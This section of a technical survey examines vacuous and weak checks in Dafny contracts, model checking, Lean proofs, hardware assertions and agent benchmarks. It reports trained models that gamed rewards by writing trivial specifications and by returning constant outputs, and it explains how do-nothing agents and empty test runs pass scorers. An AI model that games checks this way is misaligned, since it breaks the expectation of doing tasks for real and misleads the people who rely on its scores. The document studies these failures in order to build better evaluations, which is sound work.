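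Fan and Yoon tested only medical tasks, and most of the judgments behind their findings came from language models. GPT-5.5 edited the responses for the deletion test, was one of the stronger judges on the panel, and graded the open-ended benchmarks, so an error that GPT models share could affect several results. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of judges from three companies, which agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with each other. The tendency to credit missing content is therefore fairly well established in medicine and science, but neither team tested judges on JSON records or tool calls, where a missing field may be easier to notice than a missing sentence.

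## Program contracts and hardware assertions that hold trivially

In formal verification, an engineer states a condition on a program or a circuit, and a proof tool tries to show that it holds in every possible case. A proof is stronger evidence than a set of passed tests, but it covers only the stated condition. If a language model writes that condition and is rewarded for each successful proof, the easiest way to get the reward is to write a condition that holds no matter what the program or circuit does.

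### Contracts that no program can break

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny method can have a contract, in which `requires` clauses (preconditions) restrict the inputs and `ensures` clauses (postconditions) restrict the outputs. This five-line method takes money out of an account:

```dafny
method Withdraw(balance: int, amount: int) returns (rest: int)
  requires 0 <= amount <= balance
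  ensures rest == balance - amount
  ensures rest >= 0
{ rest := balance - amount; }
```

The verifier proves that for every input x that meets the precondition, the output y meets the postconditions:

*if Pre(x) then Post(x, y)*

This has the same form as the invoice checks, with the `requires` clause as the "if" part. Either of two edits makes the proof trivial. Changing the precondition to `requires false` means that no input meets it, so there is nothing to prove, and the method verifies even if its body sets `rest` to 7. Replacing the two postconditions with `ensures true` makes every output acceptable, including 7.

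*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls both edits, `requires false` and `ensures true`, vacuous. Under the definitions used for the invoice, only `requires false` produces a vacuous pass. `ensures true` applies to every input but accepts any output, so it is a weak check, and the weakest one possible.

A method's callers can expose a precondition of `false` or a postcondition of `true`, because Dafny verifies each call against the method's contract and ignores its body. Dafny must prove the precondition at each call, so no working program can call a method that requires `false`. A method with `ensures true` can be called, but its contract gives Dafny no information about the result, so Dafny may be unable to prove the caller's own contract. A program with only one method has no such caller, and 469 of the 606 programs in DafnyBench, a widely used collection, have only one method.

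### Antecedent failure and how to detect it

Hardware engineers met the same problem in the 1990s. They use *model checking*, in which a tool explores every state that a design can reach and decides whether a property holds. The standard example is the property that an acknowledgement eventually follows every request:

*AG(req → AF ack)*

The hardware property AG(request → AF response) means that in every reachable state, if there is a request, a response follows sooner or later on every path. A design that never produces a request satisfies this property. Beatty and Bryant named the problem *antecedent failure* in 1994, because the antecedent, or "if" part, is never true. According to Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs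 of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

Beer and colleagues detect vacuity by changing part of the formula and running the model checker again. In their definition, a formula passes vacuously if any other formula could replace some part of it without affecting the result. Trying every replacement is impossible, but if the part occurs only once, it is enough to try the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. That replacement is *false* for the "then" part of a conditional and *true* for the "if" part.

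Their method covered only a limited class of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, extended it to a much richer logic and required every part of the formula to matter. In their definition, a system satisfies a formula φ vacuously if it satisfies φ and some subformula ψ does not affect φ in that system, meaning that replacing ψ with *true* gives the same result as replacing it with *false*.

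Two replacements in the request formula are informative. Replacing *AF ack* with *false* gives *AG(req → false)*, which means that no request ever comes. Replacing *req* with *true* gives *AG(AF ack)*, which means that acknowledgements keep coming whether or not there are requests. The table shows the results of both replacements for three designs.

| Design | Original formula | "No request ever comes" | "Acknowledgements keep coming" | Verdict |
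|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never produces a request or an acknowledgement | pass | pass | fail | vacuous: *AF ack* has no effect |
| May receive requests, and sends an acknowledgement every third clock cycle regardless | pass | fail | pass | vacuous: *req* has no effect |
| May receive requests, and acknowledges only those | pass | fail | fail | not vacuous |

The failures in the third row are useful. When "no request ever comes" fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a run that contains a request. Because the design satisfies the original formula, an acknowledgement follows in that run. Kupferman and Vardi call such a run an *interesting witness*. It shows an engineer a case that tests the property, as a line with a correct price would for the invoice.

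In the second design, requests do come and the property applies to them, so this is not antecedent failure. The definition flags the design because it satisfies a stronger property than the engineer asked for, which may be harmless. This could help explain why Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, dispute that vacuous passes always matter. They cite studies in which engineers did not consider every detected vacuity a problem. They also point out that some definitions need slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest.

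Formulas that repeat a part are harder to handle. Gurfinkel and Chechik discuss *AG(p → AX p)*, which means that whenever p is true, it is also true in the next state. A vacuity check has to replace both occurrences of p together. In a design with a single state, every formula keeps its value forever, so every replacement passes and the property counts as vacuous. If an engineer adds an unrelated signal that switches on and off, replacing p with that signal makes the formula fail, so the property no longer counts as vacuous even though nothing about p has changed. Gurfinkel and Chechik therefore propose a definition that gives the same verdict for designs with equivalent behaviour.

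Some properties are vacuous in every system, as a contract with `requires false` is for every method. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* treats this as a defect of the properties themselves, which a tool can find without a design. People who know formal logic make such mistakes too. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked users to formalise the requirement that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One user with a background in formal logic wrote, in effect:

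*at some time in the first 30 seconds: if speed > 100, then speed > 100 for the next 20 seconds*

The user wrote "if ... then" where the requirement has "and", so every vehicle satisfies the resulting formula. The formula only requires the conditional to be true at one moment in the 30 seconds. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in that time, the conditional is true at that moment. If the speed is above 100 throughout, the conditional is true at the start. Dokhanchi and colleagues' tool reports such formulas before any testing begins. It also searches recorded test runs for vacuous passes that depend on the system's behaviour.

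### Rewarding proofs alone

A model that writes contracts for existing code can learn to write trivial ones. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to add specifications to Dafny programs. Their first reward gave credit for code that compiled and for specifications that the verifier could prove. The verification rate rose, but the specifications became weaker as training went on. The models left out clauses they could not get verified and wrote trivial ones that passed.

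They then added a reward for a specification at least as strong as a reference. It depends on two implications, which Dafny has to prove:

1. *Pre_ref → Pre_gen*: the generated precondition accepts every input that the reference accepts.
2. *Pre_ref → (Post_gen → Post_ref)*: on those inputs, the generated postcondition guarantees at least as much as the reference.

For the withdrawal method, `requires false` fails the first test because a valid amount doesn't imply *false*. `ensures true` fails the second because *true* doesn't imply that `rest` is the difference. With this reward, the verification rate was slightly lower but the specifications were much stronger. On 300 programs of a kind not used in training, the largest 14-billion-parameter model's first attempt verified 14.0% of the time, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning.

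The reliability of the tests depends on the references, though, and a language model wrote those too. If a reference has the postcondition *true*, the second implication holds for any generated postcondition. If its precondition is *false*, both implications hold whatever the model writes. The reward also stops rising once a specification is as strong as the reference, even if both are incomplete.

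### Testing a specification with impossible outputs

Huang and colleagues replace the reference with tests that a good specification should reject. They run a method on an input, record its output and change the output to a wrong value. The method is deterministic, so it can never produce this pair of input and wrong output. A specification rejects the pair if Pre is true and Post is false for it.

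One of their examples is a method that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The weak specification requires a non-empty array and ensures that the result is at least as large as every element. The stronger one drops the requirement and also ensures that, if the array is not empty, the result is one of its elements.

| Input | Correct output | Altered output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
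|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |
| **Rejected** | | | **1/4** | **3/4** |

Both specifications accept the last pair vacuously, but for different reasons. The weak one's precondition excludes empty arrays, so it is false here. The stronger one applies to empty arrays, but 99 is trivially at least as large as every element because there are no elements. To reject the pair, a specification needs an extra clause requiring the result to be −1 for an empty array.

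The reward has four parts:

*r = 0.05 (usable code) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × share of impossible pairs rejected*

A candidate earns the later parts of the score only if it passes the earlier stages. Huang and colleagues give zero to any candidate that changes the program or adds an `assume` statement, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. They also give zero to trivial specifications, such as `requires false` and `ensures true`. The next table shows why they need this last rule.

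| Candidate | Reward without the rule | Reward with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful, compiles, but the proof fails | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| `requires false` | 0.50 | 0 |
| Verified, rejects 1 of 4 pairs | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Verified, rejects 3 of 4 pairs | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Without the rule, an empty contract scores more than twice as much as a serious attempt whose proof fails. Suppose a serious attempt always compiles, verifies with probability p and, when it verifies, rejects a share q of the pairs. Its expected reward is 0.20 + p(0.30 + 0.50q), which exceeds 0.50 only if

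*p > 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50q)*

p has to be above 0.375 even if verified attempts reject every pair, and above about 0.55 if they reject half. Models are often well below these values. After training, only 10.4% of the 7-billion-parameter model's single attempts on the main test set were verified, although those programs are harder than the training ones.

A rule that only matches the text `requires false` would miss equivalents such as `requires a.Length < 0`, which no array can meet. That contract would still score 0.50 for verifying, although it would reject no pairs. A more general test is whether the verifier can prove *false* from the preconditions alone.

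Huang and colleagues compared their reward with their own version of the Re:Form reward. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 232 programs, with eight attempts per program. *Completeness* is the share of impossible pairs rejected.

| Training | Verified | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 11.21% | 21.35% |
| Re:Form-style reward | 14.22% | 19.98% |
| SpecRL | 16.81% | 27.00% |

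The paper's headline gains of 49.96% and 26.46% over supervised training are relative, and each is less than six percentage points. SpecRL still had higher completeness than the Re:Form-style reward at all four model sizes.

A weak reference specification can limit what a model learns. In one case, a method searches a list for a name and returns whether it found it. The reference postcondition says only that if the result is true, a match exists. It is vacuously true whenever the result is false, so it accepts a search that misses every match, and it rejects only two of eight impossible pairs. The model trained with the Re:Form-style reward added the reverse condition for the first item in the list. Its specification rejects five of the pairs and already earns full marks because it is stronger than the reference. The SpecRL model extended the condition to the whole list, and its specification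 rejects all eight.

Huang and colleagues retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model without each part of the reward in turn to measure that part's effect. Without the impossible pairs, completeness on single attempts fell from 22.24% to 19.11%. Without the reward for verification, completeness rose to 29.42%, but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning. Rewarding rejection alone carries this risk because `ensures false` rejects every impossible pair but also every correct output. The completeness figures evidently include specifications that failed verification, so part of any gain may come from contracts that are too strict.

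They did not retrain a model without the rule that gives trivial specifications a reward of zero, so the rule's effect on the results is unknown. The argument for the rule therefore rests on the reward arithmetic and on what Yan and colleagues observed.

### Theorems with contradictory hypotheses

Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, has an equivalent of `requires false`. Developers who train models to prove theorems need many formal statements, so they have other models translate problems from ordinary text. A faulty translation can contain hypotheses that contradict each other:

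```lean
theorem bad (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x > 3) (h₂ : x < 2) : x ^ 2 = 7 := by
  exfalso
  linarith
```

No number is both above 3 and below 2, so Lean accepts the proof and would accept one for any other conclusion. A model rewarded for this proof has learned to spot a contradiction without showing anything about squares.

A translation pipeline can filter out such statements by replacing the conclusion with `False` and running a prover on the result. If the prover succeeds, the hypotheses contradict each other, so the pipeline discards the statement. This is close to Beer and colleagues' method, which also replaces the "then" part with *false*.

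The filter can show that hypotheses are contradictory, but it can't show that they are consistent, because the prover may be too weak to find a contradiction. Proving consistency requires a witness, such as x = 5 for the single hypothesis x > 3. Even with consistent hypotheses, a translation can be bad because its conclusion is too weak, as when the original problem requires a proof that x² > 9 and the translation requires only x² > 0.

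### Assertions for hardware

Language models now also write the properties that engineers check on chip designs. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 earlier systems that used language models for this or related work and finds that none checked for vacuity. The paper's own system discards vacuous security properties before translating the rest into assertions for a model checker. It reached an average coverage of about 88% and found five bugs in a deliberately faulty version of the OpenTitan chip.

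For vacuity, they adopt nine theorems from the literature as rules. The theorem about replacing a subformula with *true* and *false* gives a usable test, as does one that turns a counterexample into a witness. Several of the others are only about how much computation the problem takes. In the logic CTL, for example, deciding whether a repeated subformula has an effect is co-NP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known.

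Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, change the design instead of the formula. GPT 5.4 writes a set of assertions, and a program then makes 20 faulty copies of the design, called mutants. If an assertion fails on a mutant, it has "killed" it. The kill rate leaves out mutants that are not meaningful hardware:

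*kill rate = killed / (total − invalid)*

If the kill rate is below 85%, the language model receives the surviving mutants and strengthens the assertions. An assertion about requests that never come will usually still hold despite any fault in how the circuit acknowledges them, so a set of such assertions would have a low kill rate.

The final kill rates were between 90% and 100% for six of seven designs. Four of the six had reached their best rate in the first round, so the experiment is more informative about measuring the assertions than about improving them. The seventh design, a memory controller, stayed at 36.8% after four rounds. Some of its mutants changed internal timing in ways that could not cause a visible failure within the number of clock cycles checked, so a low kill rate does not prove that the assertions are weak.

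A high mutation kill rate also does not show that every assertion tests something. The rate applies to the whole set, so a vacuous assertion can go unnoticed if the others kill the mutants. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report no separate vacuity rate. They suggest a satisfiability check for strict vacuity, which could determine whether each assertion's "if" part can ever be true.

### Deny rules that cover no request

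The access-control audit described in the opening section does give a rate for individual conditions. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, three language models wrote the 113 clauses from prose descriptions of five policies, and 12 of them covered no request. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four of those 12, Sonnet 5.5 five and Haiku 5.5 three. None of the clauses written by a human author was vacuous.

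Of the 109 clauses based on an explicit restriction in the text, 63 failed the soundness check because they would have denied a request that the policy grants. The usual cause was a sentence such as "only the sales department can view invoices", which another rule in the same policy contradicts. A narrower clause is less likely to deny a granted request, and a clause that covers no requests can't deny one. If a developer used soundness alone as a training reward, a model could get the maximum reward by writing clauses about requests that don't exist.

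A clause can also cover nothing because it uses the wrong name. To test this, the researchers deliberately used the informal terms from the prose, such as "create", where the system has only operations like `createOneTimeWorkOrder`. All six resulting clauses covered nothing but passed as sound.

The remedy is to require that each clause cover at least one request. The program already goes through every request to check soundness, so it can count the covered requests in the same pass. It is less clear what to do with a clause that covers none. All three models wrote such a clause for the rule about registered private receivers, and all three had interpreted the rule correctly. The clause would start to apply if a registered receiver joined the system later, so a developer might prefer to keep it and mark it as untested.

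### When the contract is given and too weak

If the developer supplies the contract and the model writes only the code, the model can't make the contract vacuous, but it can exploit one that is weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny code for programming problems. The reward was 1 for verified code and 0.1 for code that compiled but did not verify. A solution got 0 if it altered the `requires` or `ensures` clauses, so adding `requires false` earned the model nothing.

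The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read the solutions to five of the problems and found that the model was often not solving them. In one, about packing cowbells, the contract demanded only this of the answer:

```dafny
ensures result >= 0
```

In one case, the model's whole program was `result := 0;`, which passes verification. In another, about the area of a farm, the prompt included a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model just called it.

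Neither solution passed vacuously, because valid inputs exist, the code runs on them, and the verifier proves something about each output. A test for contradictory preconditions would find no fault in either contract. Testing the contracts on impossible outputs would expose the first, because `result >= 0` accepts any nonnegative wrong answer, but not the second, which is exact.

Tan addressed this by filtering the problems. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one for difficulty, how well its contract matched the text, and how much the contract gave away. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 problems from a larger collection, including only 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first experiment.

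In a new run on the filtered problems, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The gap between 0.581 and 0.247 doesn't measure how much of the first result came from weak contracts, because Tan also removed easy problems, added new sources and changed the answer format. When a later version let the model read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times, the share of filtered problems it solved rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

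## Benchmark tasks and test suites passed by doing nothing

Benchmarks for AI agents often grade the final state of the agent's environment. After the run, the scorer compares a database or folder with the expected result, or runs tests on it. An agent that does nothing gets full marks if the expected result matches the starting state, or if the tests passed before the run.

### Scoring by the final state

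τ-bench, a benchmark from 2024, simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. The agent talks with a simulated customer, looks up records and changes a database, all under a written policy. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, gives the reward as a product of two conditions, each worth 1 or 0:

*reward = (final database equals expected database) × (agent told the customer every required fact)*

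The scorer gets the expected database by replaying a list of correct actions on a fresh copy.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a task in which a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and refuse. The scoring checks the final database and any facts the agent was required to state. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and this task has no required facts, so an agent that ends the conversation at once earns the full reward. The database check is a correct absence, because the database should stay the same. The fact check is a vacuous pass, because the list of required facts is empty. Neither check tests whether the agent looked up the ticket or refused the refund.

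Zhu and colleagues ran a *do-nothing agent*, which returns immediately. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and about 7 of the 115 retail tasks (6.0%). An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. A second trivial agent, which replied with everything in the database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Its extra passes came from tasks where the reply must include a particular fact. The scorer accepts that fact anywhere in the reply, so those checks are weak rather than vacuous.

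Zhu and colleagues say that τ-bench overestimates performance by 38%. This holds for the do-nothing agent, whose whole score is inflation by the earlier formula, but a capable agent may well look up the ticket and refuse for the right reason. The 38% is better read as the share of tasks on which an agent that does nothing gets the same score as one that refuses for the right reason.

These tasks test restraint. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 episodes on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Without extra safeguards, agents made a forbidden change to the database in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail episodes. Comparing the final databases catches such changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) goes further and describes the comparison as capturing whether the agent understood the task. That is plausible only when the task calls for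 a change.

Several models have scored below the do-nothing agent, which passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 model configurations on these tasks with the same agent software. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. DeepSeek R1 passed only five tasks, so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19, either by changing something it shouldn't have or by not completing a valid run.

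Real agents compare even worse with the do-nothing agent under *pass^k*, which measures how often an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so it scores 38% for any k. A real agent with an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt at every task would score 13% for k = 4.

### What later versions changed

Princeton University publishes results for both the original airline tasks and a cleaned subset. *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 13 agents with scores from 21.3% to 58.8%, and four of the agents score below 38%. It also warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* drops those 24 tasks and also lists 13 agents, with scores from 32.1% to 83.1% on the remaining 26.

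The reasons for dropping tasks include wrong answer keys, answer keys that break the policy, ambiguous descriptions and dates in the past, but not being easy to pass by doing nothing. Princeton gives no score for a do-nothing agent on the subset. Based on the published counts, it could be anywhere from 0, if all 19 tasks that such an agent passes were dropped, to 73% (19/26), if none were.

τ²-bench has changed its retail scoring more than its airline scoring. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the release of October 2025 scored both domains with the original two conditions. The release of March 2026 added statements for a language model to judge on 112 of the 114 retail tasks, but only 40 of those tasks have any statements. On the other 72 the list is empty, and the scorer has to count an empty list as a pass, since otherwise no agent could succeed. The airline tasks kept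 the original conditions.

A do-nothing agent can therefore pass any airline task in which the correct solution changes nothing and the customer needs no particular fact. Either the agent or the customer must end the conversation, though, or the evaluator gives the run a zero.

*AppSci-Bench* has models build such an airline agent and keeps the original reward so that scores remain comparable. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but its verdict doesn't count toward the score, so an agent that does nothing can still earn credit.

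### Testing a refusal

Besides checking that the database is unchanged, a benchmark can require the log to contain a call that retrieved the customer's ticket. It can also require the agent to tell the customer why the airline won't cancel. A third option is to pair the task with another in which the customer makes the same request but holds a refundable ticket, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly.

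| Behaviour when asked to cancel | Database only | Lookup required | Reason required | Paired task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Always says the ticket is non-refundable | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Looks up the ticket, then always says that | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Looks up the ticket and applies the policy | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Only the paired task rejects all three faulty agents. It requires an extra task, though, and an agent that decides by tossing a coin still passes a quarter of the pairs. The two requests also have to be worded alike, or the agent could tell them apart without opening the database.

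A scorer that requires a particular lookup can reject a good agent that found the same information elsewhere, such as in the customer's profile, while one that searches the conversation for evidence can accept a bad agent. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that writes scorers for agent tasks, describes an example from τ²-bench. A scorer written by another system accepted a run because the conversation contained a date of birth, although the database held no record of an identity check. When the lookup or check leaves a record, the scorer can read that record instead of relying on the conversation.

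A language model usually has to judge whether the stated reason is right, but Im's results show why it shouldn't replace the database comparison. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change. The main judge passed 10 or 11 of them, even with the policy document or the full transcript. The strongest judge passed six. With the policy document, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct episodes.

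Im's own rule-based evaluator detected all 11 without a language model. It checks whether the task required a change and whether the agent made one. If the task required no change and the agent made none, it records a "correct refusal", so a do-nothing agent would get that label on such tasks too.

### Reporting what an idle agent scores

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, which covers task design, outcome scoring and reporting. One item is that the expected final state should be complex enough that trivial changes won't reach it. Another is that benchmark developers should report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA met the second item, because it reported results for a search engine. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a do-nothing agent passed 4.4%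 of tasks. The judge accepted an empty reply where the expected answer was "N/A".

Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) report a do-nothing baseline for *MultiVerse*, a benchmark in which agents run errands across simulated versions of 35 services, such as Gmail and Slack. The do-nothing agent makes no tool calls and sends the same uninformative reply to every task. It passed 0 of 397 tasks, though the total is given as 396 elsewhere in the paper.

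One reason is that the correct solution changes a database in 389 of the 396 tasks. Another is that *MultiVerse* also scores what the agent says. Program code and a language model check the final databases. If a task has a reference answer, a language model also compares the agent's last message with that answer, which covers requests for information that require no database change. An agent succeeds only if it passes every check that applies to the task.

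Some checks in *MultiVerse* can still pass vacuously. When Yang and colleagues reviewed 180 verdicts on individual instructions, they counted a conditional instruction as followed if the action that triggers it never occurred. This can't help an idle agent, because the agent must also complete the task.

At most seven tasks in *MultiVerse* are ones in which nothing should change, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent declines a request outright when it should. A benchmark can reach zero by having almost no such tasks, so the zero doesn't show that *MultiVerse* tests refusals well.

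*MultiVerse* also shows that an agent can skip a required step and still pass, even when it isn't idle. In one group of tasks, the agent has to ask the user for information that none of the services contain. Across all models, 248 attempts in this group passed although the user never replied. In 169 of them, the agent picked one of several equally possible options and happened to match the answer key. On a task about choosing a playlist, the agent picked the same title in all 45 such successes. Yang and colleagues point out that these attempts would fail if the answer key named another option, so a paired version of each task would expose the guess.

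Publishing the baseline is cheap, but readers then have to take it into account. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark in which agents label datasets on a limited budget, builds it into the score. If s is the agent's score, b the score of an agent that gives only fallback answers, and a the highest possible score, the adjusted score is

*(s − b) / (a − b)*

For the airline tasks, with b = 0.38 and a = 1, the adjustment turns 54% into 0.26, 38% into 0 and 10% into −0.45. It makes the credit for doing nothing visible but doesn't change how agents rank.

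An empty submission can also earn much of a graded score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which agents collect trade records from a faulty data service. An empty data file with tidy metadata and a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1. One check relied on self-attestation, comparing the number of submitted records with the number stated in the agent's own metadata.

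Running a do-nothing baseline reveals checks that reward inaction, but not those that reward careless work. To find the latter, *CogArena* (2026), which has agents take part in psychology experiments, used a program that presses random valid keys. The developers tightened, replaced or dropped several checks that the program had passed too easily.

### Tasks where the right answer is no call

Some tests of tool calling include requests that none of the available tools can handle. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, for example, has a category in which every function is irrelevant, so the correct response is to call none. A model that never calls a tool scores 100% on such tasks and 0% on tasks that need a call, so its overall score equals the share of tasks that need no call.

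Suppose that share is 30%. The next table compares three models, assuming that a model that always calls a tool makes the right call whenever one is needed.

| Model | No-call tasks | Tasks that need a call | Overall | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never calls a tool | 100% | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Always calls a tool | 0% | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| Right 60% of the time on both | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

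The overall score ranks the model that never declines above the one that shows some judgement. Averaging the two rates corrects the order, but readers have to know that a model that makes no decision scores 50%. A no-call score is not very informative on its own, because a broken model can reach 100% by never making a call.

A model can also pass a no-call task by accident. If the scorer treats a call it can't parse as no call, a malformed call to the wrong tool passes. The scorer therefore needs to distinguish a reply that declines to call a tool from output it can't parse. Cursor similarly had to start counting Composer's invalid calls.

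Training data can also favour abstention when results are missing. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes controllers that decide whether an agent should act or hand over to a human. To label each option, the researchers copied a τ²-bench conversation, forced one action and continued for a fixed number of turns. Most copies stopped before the agent or customer had ended the conversation, so the evaluator gave them zero. Only handing over could score above zero, because it ends the conversation by itself. The controllers chose to hand over in all 6,771 decisions. The researchers attribute this to the cut-off and draw no conclusion about whether the controllers can choose well.

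### Test runs without tests

Coding benchmarks run software tests on the agent's work, and a test run can be empty. The test program may look in the wrong folder, or the agent may have renamed or deleted the test file. Some test programs treat this as an error. Python's `unittest` reported success for a run with no tests until version 3.12 introduced a separate exit code. A scorer can also make the mistake itself:

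```python
ok = all(status == "passed" for status in results.values())
```

If `results` is empty, `ok` is true. A safer scorer starts from the names of the tests it expects:

```python
ok = all(results.get(name) == "passed" for name in expected_tests)
```

A missing test now counts as a failure. The list of names must not be empty and must come from somewhere the agent can't write to.

Tests can also run without the data they are meant to compare outputs with. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that a faulty setup left the scorer for one task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, without its reference data. It accepted outputs that the repaired scorer rejects. The average pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% in the next version, a drop that also reflects ordinary variation between runs.

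### Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it

Running the full test suite shows nothing about an agent's work if every test already passed before the agent started. SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real software problems reported on GitHub, addresses this by running the tests before and after applying the human developers' fix.

| Before the fix | After the fix | What the test can show |
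|---|---|---|
| fail | pass | whether the agent made the requested change |
| pass | pass | whether the agent broke something that worked |
| fail | fail | nothing about this task |
| pass | fail | the fix changed behaviour that the test demands |

Each task needs at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it, or an empty patch would solve the task. Tests that pass both before and after the fix are also useful, since an agent could otherwise fix the problem by removing a feature. But an empty patch passes all of these, so it can score well if the reward is the share of tests passed. Suppose a task has 3 tests of the first kind and 47 of the second. An empty patch earns 47/50, or 0.94, while a patch that passes two of the first kind but breaks four of the second earns 45/50, or 0.90. SWE-bench avoids this by requiring every test in both groups to pass.

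*Screen2Bench* (2026) turns screen recordings into computer tasks. Each task must start unsolved, and its checks must reject both incomplete runs and the correct final states of other tasks. Of 46 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 produced with a baseline method, 40 failed these and related tests, and 27 had checks that accepted an incomplete run. With the *Screen2Bench* method, 3 of 40 tasks failed.

A test that fails before the fix can still accept a wrong patch. Zhu and colleagues describe a SWE-bench task about fitting a curve to data with missing values. In the test, the x and y values are missing in the same rows. One agent's patch removed missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns had different lengths. The patch passed, although it doesn't work when only one of the two values is missing. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues cite an audit that found that wrong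 patches passed the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human developers had screened.

A test may also fail before the fix just because it imports a function that doesn't exist yet. If the rest of the test only loops over an empty list, any function with the right name will make it pass. Running the test on an empty patch and on the correct one won't reveal this, because it fails on the first and passes on the second, as a good test would. Zhang and colleagues add a third candidate, the correct patch with one of its new lines removed, which a good set of tests will usually reject.

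*Veritas*, by Zhang and colleagues, rewrites a scorer if it accepts a result known to be wrong, such as untouched files in a task that requires work. But when the agent should refuse, an untouched database is the correct final state, so a scorer that checks only the database can't tell a proper refusal from an idle agent. For τ²-bench, *Veritas* therefore gives its scorers the conversation as well as the database before and after the run.

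## Scoring rules for checks that do not apply

When a check has nothing to test, the scorer can count it as a pass, leave it out of the total, count it as a failure or set the whole score to zero. The developer can also rewrite the check to require what is missing. Recent systems use all five treatments, often several at once. Which treatment is safe depends mainly on whether the task or the model's own output makes the check inapplicable.

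### Counting a pass, with evidence of the absence

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) describes Sauron, a language-model judge that grades an agent's work against a rubric. Suppose the rubric requires a financial report to show negative numbers in parentheses, but the report contains none. Sauron's instructions tell it to award the point, because nothing in the report breaks the rule. Its verdicts are binary, so the alternative would be to deny the report the point because the company had no losses.

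The judge has to cite evidence that the item is absent, such as the output of a script that scanned the report and found no negative numbers. An exploratory search that returns nothing does not count. Neither does a shortened view of a long text, because the item may be in the part the judge has not seen. To show that an agent never called a tool, a program checks every recorded call. If the judge cannot establish what the criterion requires, it withholds the point and notes that evidence is missing.

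Confirming that something is absent can be expensive. Sauron cost $298 to run on 100 personal-assistant tasks, against $388 for its strongest competitor. On TRAIL, a benchmark of agent errors, each criterion required that a record of the agent's actions contain no error of a certain type. Sauron cost $841 there, about twice as much as either of the other judges. Sanayei and colleagues explain that ruling out a type of error can require examining the whole record.

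A scan that finds no negative numbers doesn't show whether the report should contain any. If the agent leaves out a loss-making division, the scan gives the same result and the judge awards the point. Only another criterion that requires the division's figures would reveal the omission.

### Leaving the check out

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow the long instructions that developers write for agents. Some constraints are conditional, such as a keyword that the output must contain if it exceeds 100 words. The evaluator first determines whether the condition holds and skips the constraint if it doesn't. But the printed formula for the success rate has no term for skipped constraints. A developer who copied it literally and divided by all the constraints in an instruction would count every skipped one as a failure.

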